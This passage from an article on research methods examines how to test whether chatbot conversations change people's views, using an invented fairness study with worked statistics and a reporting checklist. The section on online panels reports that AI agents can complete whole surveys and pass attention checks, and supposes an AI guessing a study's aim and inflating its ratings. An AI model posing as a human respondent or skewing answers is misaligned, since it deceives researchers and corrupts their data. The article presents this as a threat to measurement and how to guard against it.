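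Power analysis, which calculates the sample size needed to detect a given effect, is a better basis for deciding how many people to recruit. *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier count that found it in only 5 of 519 experimental papers at CHI. However, the calculation is reliable only if the assumed effect size is realistic. *Bridging Instead of Replacing Online Coding Communities with AI* (2026) calculated that it needed 27 participants, using an effect size from pilot studies of f = 0.7, which corresponds to a difference of 1.4 SD between two conditions. Pilot studies are usually small, so a large effect in one may be mostly due to chance. If the real effect is half as large, the study needs roughly four times as many people. University of Virginia Library's *Assessing Type S and Type M Errors* lists overestimated effect sizes in power calculations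 among the main reasons for misleading results.

*A Systematic Survey of Empirical User Studies of Unintentional Information Disclosure* (2025), which covers research on how people reveal private information by accident, found a median of 390 participants for experiments and 20 for interviews. By that standard, the 20 people in *AI and My Values* are about normal for an interview study but few for an experiment.

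*How WEIRD is CHI?* (Linxen, Sturm and colleagues, 2021) found that 73% of findings in the 2016 to 2020 CHI proceedings came from Western samples, which represent less than 12% of the world's population. Only 39% of papers with human participants named the participants' country. In papers that reported education, around 70% of participants had been to college. *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) notes that 81% of the CHI papers studied people from the country where the researchers worked.

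Later counts in related fields look similar. *How WEIRD is Usable Privacy and Security Research?* (2023) classed 79% of samples as Western, and *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) found that 75% of human-robot interaction studies took place in Western countries.

These shares mean that a claim about "people" often rests on data from one part of the world, though they don't show how different the results would be elsewhere. People in other places may differ in how they answer questions as well as in their opinions. One Korean participant in *AI and My Values* thought that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale. If so, the same change of mind could produce a smaller change in ratings in South Korea than in the United States.

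### Credit, acquaintance and familiarity with AI

Students have particular reasons to go along with a researcher. Druckman and Kam say that students are used to following instructions from professors, and they count this as an advantage in economics experiments with complicated rules. In the invented study, the same habit gives students a reason to choose the revision.

Course credit adds to the pressure if the person who grants it also runs the study. Even if a student knows that her answers don't affect her marks, she may not want to disappoint someone who will read her next essay. The researcher should have the department grant the credit, give it to everyone who turns up, and offer an alternative task so that nobody has to take part. The researcher can also easily tell students before the final question that they have already earned their credit.

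Knowing the researcher has a similar effect, even when no marks are involved. Someone who joins because a friend is running the study may see a positive result as a favour, and participants who know each other can also tell each other what the study is about. Interviewer effects were strong even between strangers in the Bangalore phone experiments, and could easily be stronger between friends. When a researcher has to recruit through her own network, she should record how each person heard about the study and have a colleague the participants don't know run the final session.

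Many student samples are also made up of people who know a lot about AI. The 31 people who completed the before-and-after surveys in *Chrysalis* (2025), a study of an AI teaching tool, came from two computer science courses, one on AI and one on machine learning. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), 96% of the 28 students came from science, technology and related subjects. Such students may guess what the researcher hopes to find, recognise which of two texts an AI wrote, and want the technology to do well. They may also be more sceptical because they know how chatbots fail, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict. Asking participants before the conversation how often they use chatbots at least lets the researcher describe the sample.

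### Online panels and AI-written answers

Online panels such as Prolific solve several of these problems. Participants don't know the researcher, they vary more in age and occupation than students do, and a few hundred can take part within days. But panel members, like students, are volunteers, and some take surveys regularly and learn to recognise common experiments.

Researchers also expect to lose some data. For *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), the team needed 296 participants but aimed for 360 because they expected poorer data from an online platform. They recruited 370, then dropped 38 who had no child aged 3 to 12. In *Multimodal Data Comprehension* (2026), researchers scattered three simple checks among the questions, such as adding 3 to 17, and replaced anyone who failed one. They had 60 online participants in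 the end and also invited eight people to think aloud in person.

A sum like this catches people who aren't paying attention, but it won't stop an AI. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood warned that AI agents can complete entire online surveys and pass the usual attention checks. Some human participants may also paste the open questions into a chatbot and submit its answers. In a study of how a chatbot changes people's definitions of fairness, a chatbot might then have already written the "before" definition.

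The effect on the results depends on how the AI responds to the experiment:

measured effect = (1 − AI share) × effect on people + AI share × effect on AI answers

Suppose 10% of the answers come from AI and the conversation moves real people by 4 points. If the AI answers similarly in both groups, the measured effect shrinks to 3.6 points. If it infers the study's purpose and raises its rating by 20 points after the persuasive conversation, the measured effect grows to 3.6 + 2 = 5.6 points. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

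A small student study has an advantage over a large online one because participants can write their definitions in a room or on a video call where a supervisor can see who is answering. The supervisor should be someone other than the study's designer. One compromise is to run the main comparison online and repeat it with a smaller supervised group, though the smaller group shouldn't be expected to give a conclusive answer alone.

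### Sound uses of small studies

A small study can help discover how a change might come about. The man in *AI and My Values* revised his view of national security after reading a fluent explanation. No rating scale would have revealed that this can happen, and a larger study can then count how often it does. Ticona, Liaqat and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *What Do We Mean by "Pilot Study"*, found that researchers at CHI use pilot studies for purposes ranging from checking procedures to justifying design choices, with no shared definition of the term. Researchers should therefore say what they wanted to learn from a pilot.

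Small samples are also good at exposing badly worded questions. If a share p of students misunderstands a question, the chance that at least one of n students does so is:

chance of seeing the problem = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of people misunderstand a question, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 24 students will misunderstand it. Asking students to think aloud while they answer makes the researcher more likely to notice the misunderstanding. If none of the 24 misunderstands the question, the true share could still be as high as about 12%, so the test is better at finding faults than at proving there are none.

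A small study can even measure an effect fairly well if each student provides many comparisons. Every student might rate 20 cases before and after talking with the chatbot about ten of them, chosen at random. The researcher compares the change in the discussed cases with the change in the others. If the persuasive effect itself varies between students with an SD of 10 points, and the change in any single rating has a random error of 15 points, then:

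standard error = √(10² ÷ students + 2 × 15² ÷ (students × cases of each kind))

With 24 students and one case of each kind, the standard error is 4.8 points, and the study can detect an effect of about 13 points with 80% power. With ten cases of each kind, the standard error falls to 2.5 points and the detectable effect to about 7. Adding more cases would help little, because it wouldn't reduce the differences between students. For the same reason, it would be a serious mistake to treat the 480 ratings as if they came from 480 people.

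*MAESTRO* (2026), a study of a chatbot that adapts its screen to the user's preferences, measured 33 students repeatedly to look for medium-sized effects. Comparing screens this way is easier than comparing arguments, because an argument about one kind of lottery may change what a student thinks of the next. The cases, such as marking group work, sharing rent and allocating places on a course, therefore need to differ enough that discussing one doesn't settle a student's view of another. If an argument also changes students' views on cases they didn't discuss, the study will underestimate the argument's effect.

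## A study designed to separate the explanations, worked in numbers

A larger version of the fairness study can test most of the explanations for the sixteen choices at once. Its data are invented, like the data for the original 24 students.

The researcher recruits 1,400 students whose own definition of "fair" comes down to equal shares. Before any conversation, the chatbot revises each definition so that people in greater need get more, and an editor matches the two texts for length and style. A computer randomly assigns the students to seven groups of 200. Three groups discuss the revision with the chatbot for 15 minutes, and three have a placebo conversation about campus food. The last group reads the case for the revision in messages the chatbot sent to another student. The recent paper *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* also used placebo conversations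 in its final survey, giving one to everyone who didn't get the openly persuasive chat.

All the students then choose in private between their own definition and the revision, labelled only A and B. Just before choosing, four of the groups read a note about what the researcher expects.

| Group | Note before the choice | Chose the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | None | 132 of 200 (66%) |
| Reading | None | 108 of 200 (54%) |
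| Placebo | None | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Chat | For the revision | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Chat | Against the revision | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Placebo | For the revision | 106 of 200 (53%) |
| Placebo | Against the revision | 94 of 200 (47%) |

### The choice straight after the conversation

The main result comes from the three groups that read no note. For the difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, in groups of n people each, the 95% confidence interval extends this far either side:

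margin = 1.96 × √((p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ n)

For the chat and placebo groups, that is 1.96 × √((0.66 × 0.34 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ 200) = 0.095, or 9.5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chat − placebo | 16 | 6 to 26 |
| Chat − reading | 12 | 2 to 22 |
| Reading − placebo | 4 | −6 to 14 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the 16 points, since the interval excludes zero. Better wording doesn't explain them either, because the placebo group chose between the same kinds of text and split evenly. Ordinary fluctuation is also an unlikely explanation, because it should affect both groups alike.

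The 12 points are what the conversation added to the effect of the arguments. This comparison would mean less if the readers had received different material from the chatbot users. In a trial on vaccination, *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025), the chatbots invited questions and showed signs of listening, while the written material was full of evidence but did neither.

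Even when the content is matched, people may spend longer on a chat. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), participants spent three minutes longer on average with a chatbot than with a single AI message. The researcher should therefore keep the readers on their page for as long as a typical chat lasts, or accept that some of the 12 points may come from extra time spent thinking about fairness.

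The reading group's lead over placebo was 4 points, but the interval reaches 14 points, almost as large as the chat's estimated effect. The result therefore doesn't show that the text had no effect.

### With a note for or against the revision

The study uses the four other groups to test whether a wish to please the researcher could explain the result, following the bounding method of de Quidt and colleagues. The note tells students that the researcher expects participants who see these instructions to choose text B more often, or less often, than they normally would. It identifies the revision only by its letter, so the choice stays blind. De Quidt and colleagues chose similar wording because it keeps both versions of the note honest, since the researcher does expect each version to shift choices in the direction it states.

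lower bound = 60 − 53 = 7 points (95% confidence interval −3 to 17)

upper bound = 70 − 47 = 23 points (95% confidence interval 14 to 32)

The lower bound is above zero, but its interval includes zero. De Quidt and colleagues also recommend a single interval that allows for both chance and demand. When the bounds are this far apart, it runs from 1.645 standard errors below the lower bound to 1.645 above the upper one, which here is −1 to 31 points. On this test, a wish to please could still account for the whole effect.

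If the true lower bound is 7 points, the researcher needs a larger sample, about 780 students in each of the two groups used to calculate the bound, to have an 80% chance of excluding zero.

The researcher can also compare students who read the same note, though this is a less cautious way to use the four groups. The chat group leads by 70 − 53 = 17 points with the note for the revision and by 60 − 47 = 13 points with the note against it. The average is 15 points, with an interval from 8 to 22. This estimate is free of demand effects only if the notes completely determine what students think the researcher wants, and a mild note may not do that after 15 minutes with a chatbot that argues for one side. The estimate suggests that a wish to please explains only a small part of the 16 points, but the researcher can't rule it out.

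### Four weeks later

The chat and placebo groups that read no note return after four weeks. Before seeing either definition again, each student considers ten cases that the chatbot never mentioned, and in each one divides £5 between two real people in different circumstances. The computer later carries out one of the ten decisions. An equal split follows the student's own definition, while a larger share for the person in greater need follows the revision. The students then choose between the two definitions again.

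| Outcome after four weeks | Chat | Placebo | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the revision | 58% | 50% | 8 points | −2 to 18 |
| Cases decided by the revision, out of ten | 5.4 | 5.0 | 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.9 |

The retained share is 8 ÷ 16, or 50%, but the data are compatible with almost any amount of fading because the interval includes both zero and 16 points, the size of the first effect. If the true difference after four weeks is 8 points, a study of this size would detect it only 36% of the time. For 80% power, the researcher would need about 600 students in each group.

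These figures also assume that all 400 students come back. In the colorectal cancer study, between 2% and 7% of each group left before the final questions, so the researchers repeated their analysis with those people counted as unchanged. Suppose only 150 students return in each group here, and the same percentages choose the revision. If we count the missing students as having kept their own definition, the revision gets 87 of 200 choices in the chat group and 75 of 200 in the placebo group, and the difference falls to 6 points.

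For the money decisions, the interval depends on how much students differ from one another. If every decision were an independent coin toss, the number of cases decided by the revision would have a standard deviation of 1.6. Some students will consistently favour equal shares and others need, so the calculation assumes 2.5:

margin = 1.96 × 2.5 × √(2 ÷ 200) = 0.49 cases

With an SD of 2, the interval would run from 0.01 to 0.79 and just exclude zero. A result that becomes significant with such a small change in the spread is weak evidence either way.

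If the extra 8 students in every 100 who still prefer the revision had switched from equal shares in all ten cases to need in all ten, the average would rise by 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 cases. The interval includes both 0.8 and zero, so the study can't show whether these students use their new definition or only say they prefer it.

### The conclusion the researcher can draw

A careful researcher could write: "Of the students who discussed a revised definition of fairness with a chatbot, 66% picked it in a private, blind choice minutes later, compared with 50% of those who had an unrelated chat and 54% of those who read the arguments. A wish to please us may have contributed to the difference. We could not establish whether the difference lasted four weeks or affected how students divided money."

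She could not conclude that talking with a chatbot changes students' idea of fairness, because that would require a difference that lasts and carries over to new cases, and both intervals include zero. Nor could she conclude that the effect disappeared within a month, or that students changed their words but not their conduct, because both intervals also include sizeable differences.

### What other results would mean

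With other results, the same design would point to other explanations. The table assumes that the intervals are narrow enough to establish each pattern.

| Pattern of results | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Chat, reading and placebo groups all choose the revision equally often, well above 50% | The revision is better written, and neither the arguments nor the conversation matters |
| Chat and reading groups are level, and both beat placebo | The arguments persuade people, and the conversation adds little |
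| Chat beats reading and placebo | The exchange itself adds something, such as answers to objections, more time on the subject or pressure to agree |
| Chat beats placebo, but the lower demand bound is below zero | A wish to please the researcher could explain the effect |
| The difference is gone after four weeks | Students forgot the arguments, changed their minds again or were only being agreeable |
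| The choice lasts, but new cases stay the same | Students prefer or remember the new wording without using it |
| New cases change, but the choice does not | Students took in the idea but prefer their own words, or the cases measure something else |
| The choice lasts, new cases change and the lower demand bound is above zero | The conversation changed how students judge fairness |

Several of these patterns have appeared in real studies, usually with some ambiguity. In two of their experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 2.9 percentage points (41%) when GPT-4o wrote both and by 3.6 points (52%) when GPT-4.5 did. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so people probably also saw more arguments than fit into 200 words.

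*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) came closer to holding the content constant by giving people the same information about recycling and public transport as an essay, a chat or a text-based game. People who chatted were more likely than essay readers to say that the subject had become more important to them. But the researchers measured this by asking people afterwards how much they had changed, and nobody reported a decrease. If people had rated the subject's importance before and after the session, some ratings would almost certainly have fallen by chance, so the question may partly have measured how much people liked the session.

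*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) tested whether conversations with a chatbot changed the behaviour of people who post toxic comments on Reddit. The transcripts alone would have suggested success, because a sizeable minority of these users reflected on their behaviour and some said they were willing to change. But the researchers could not detect any difference in later behaviour between the users who had a conversation and a control group. Users who had a reflective conversation did not change more than those who had a hostile one.

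### Registering the plan in advance

With seven groups and several outcomes, a researcher can easily get a significant result by chance. If she runs four independent tests at the 0.05 level and nothing has any effect, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. *Preregistration and Transparency*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of the parapsychologist Daryl Bem, who tested whether people could guess the future position of five kinds of picture. He reported success with erotic pictures, at p = 0.013. The usual correction for five tests requires a p-value below 0.01, so the result would not have been significant after correction.

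The remedy is to register the study, which means putting a dated plan in a public archive before collecting data. For the fairness study, the plan should contain at least:

- the main comparison (chat against placebo, in the first choice, without a note), with everything else labelled secondary
- the number of students in each group, the reason for it and the rule for when to stop recruiting
- the exact wording of the questions, the notes and the ten money cases, and which division counts as following the revision
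- the rules for leaving people out, which must be the same in every group, and for handling those who don't return
- the formulas for the effect and the demand bounds, and the smallest effect that would matter
- the chatbot's exact version, settings and instructions
- the results that would count against the claim

The chapter also includes advice from the psychologist David Bakan, who told students in the 1960s to fill in their results tables with made-up data before running a study. If the researcher had done that with the invented figures for the money cases, she would have seen that 200 students per group are too few.

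According to the Center for Open Science's *Choosing the Right Preregistration Template*, the short AsPredicted registration form requires only the number of observations the researcher will collect, whereas the longer template may require a detailed justification. The longer one is better here because a vague plan does little good. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in leading economics journals. They found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until the result is significant), but studies that also had a full analysis plan showed signs of less p-hacking.

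The evidence from psychology is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 registered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. The registered studies had larger samples and more often included a power analysis, but they did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects. Three earlier comparisons did find fewer positive results. All three included registered reports, a stricter format in which reviewers assess the plan before the researcher collects data. In one of them, 44% of registered reports had a positive result, compared with 96% of ordinary papers.

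The results may be weak partly because researchers often depart from their plans. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024) cites two counts in psychology, in which 59% and 93% of registered studies had at least one deviation. Reviewers rarely notice these deviations. In a survey cited by Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026) in *RegCheck*, only 34% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registration in the previous two years. Their tool uses a language model to compare a plan with the finished paper and shows the matching passages so that a person can check its verdict.

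Some deviations from the plan are sensible, such as leaving out 12 students because the chatbot crashed, even if the plan didn't cover crashes. A deviation becomes a problem when the result influences the decision to make it. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) gives the example of a researcher who combines several groups only after the planned comparison has failed. In the fairness study, combining all three chat groups and all three placebo groups gives a difference of 15 points, with an interval from 10 to 21. This leaves the question about demand unanswered, though it looks much more convincing than a lower bound of 7 points with an interval that includes zero. A researcher who reported only the combined figure would be hiding the weakest part of her evidence.

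### A version for 60 people

Few student projects can recruit 1,400 people. Shrinking the design to two groups of 30 would leave a margin of about 25 points either side of the 16-point difference. With 60 people, it is better to ask a smaller question, whether the conversation changes verdicts on specific cases, and to extend the earlier 20-case design, in which each student serves as her own comparison:

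1. Each student privately rates the fairness of 20 short and quite different cases from 0 to 100.
2. The computer picks ten cases at random for her to discuss. For all 20, it also draws a direction, up or down. The chatbot argues in that direction for the ten discussed cases.
3. She rates all 20 cases again on a plain form. Her score for each case is how far the rating moved in the direction drawn.
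4. She reads a note which says that the researcher expects people to disagree with the chatbot more than they normally would. Then she rates eight of the cases once more, four discussed and four not.
5. Four weeks later, she rates all 20 again.

Because a direction is drawn for the undiscussed cases too, ordinary drift affects both sets equally. The effect is the average score for discussed cases minus the average for undiscussed ones. With the same assumptions about spread as for 24 students, the standard error falls from 2.5 points to 1.6, so the study can detect an effect of about 4.4 points with 80% power. If 50 students return after four weeks, it can detect an effect of 4.8 points, which is 60% of an 8-point effect.

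Step 4 replaces the four extra groups. De Quidt and colleagues found that adding the signal at the end, for people who had already answered without one, gave similar results to using separate groups. A small study can also leave out the signal in the chatbot's favour, because only the lower bound matters for deciding whether there is an effect. Suppose the effect is 8 points in step 3 and 6 points after the note. With only eight cases the interval is wider, from about 2 to 10 points, but it excludes zero. Students may resist the note to stay consistent with the ratings they have just given, so the true lower bound could be somewhat lower.

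The small version can't show whether conversation works better than text, or whether students adopt a new definition. It also can't measure carry-over to the undiscussed cases, because it uses them as the comparison.

### A checklist for reading a published claim

Two existing checklists cover what a paper should report. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items for randomised trials, including any unplanned outcomes, with the reason for adding them, and the number of people in each group with data at each time point. *GUIDE-LLM* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) covers studies that use language models. Its items include the exact model version instead of a label such as "ChatGPT", the full instructions, whether the model remembered earlier conversations, and any ties between the researchers and AI companies. Sharing the transcripts is optional,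 though without them nobody else can check what the chatbot argued.

A paper can report all of this and still draw the wrong conclusion. The following questions are about whether the evidence supports the claim.

| Question to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| What exactly changed: a verdict, an attitude, a ranking of values or a definition? | The title says "values", but the study measured a few ratings |
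| Did people answer the same question before and after? | The wording changed, or people only said how much they felt they had changed |
| What did the comparison group do? | There was none, or its chatbot pushed people the other way |
| Did the researcher assign people to groups at random? | People chose their own group, or the analysis sorts them by their final choice |
| Could the chatbot, its designer or an interviewer see the answer? | People answered inside the chat or in front of the designer |
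| Could people guess the hoped-for result, and did the researcher test whether that mattered? | The paper only mentions that few participants guessed the aim |
| If there was a final choice, what share would pick that option without the conversation? | The paper compares the result with 50% |
| How wide is the confidence interval for the difference between groups? | The paper gives only a p-value, or treats "not significant" as "no effect" |
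| Did anyone measure the effect again later, and how many people came back? | The word "lasting" rests on one follow-up, or more people dropped out of one group |
| Did the change appear in new cases or in real conduct? | Every outcome repeats the cases or phrases from the chat |
| Does the registered plan name the same main outcome, sample size and exclusions as the paper? | There is no plan, its date is later than the data, or the paper doesn't explain the differences |
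| Who took part, and does the claim go beyond them? | Students at one university become "people" in the abstract |
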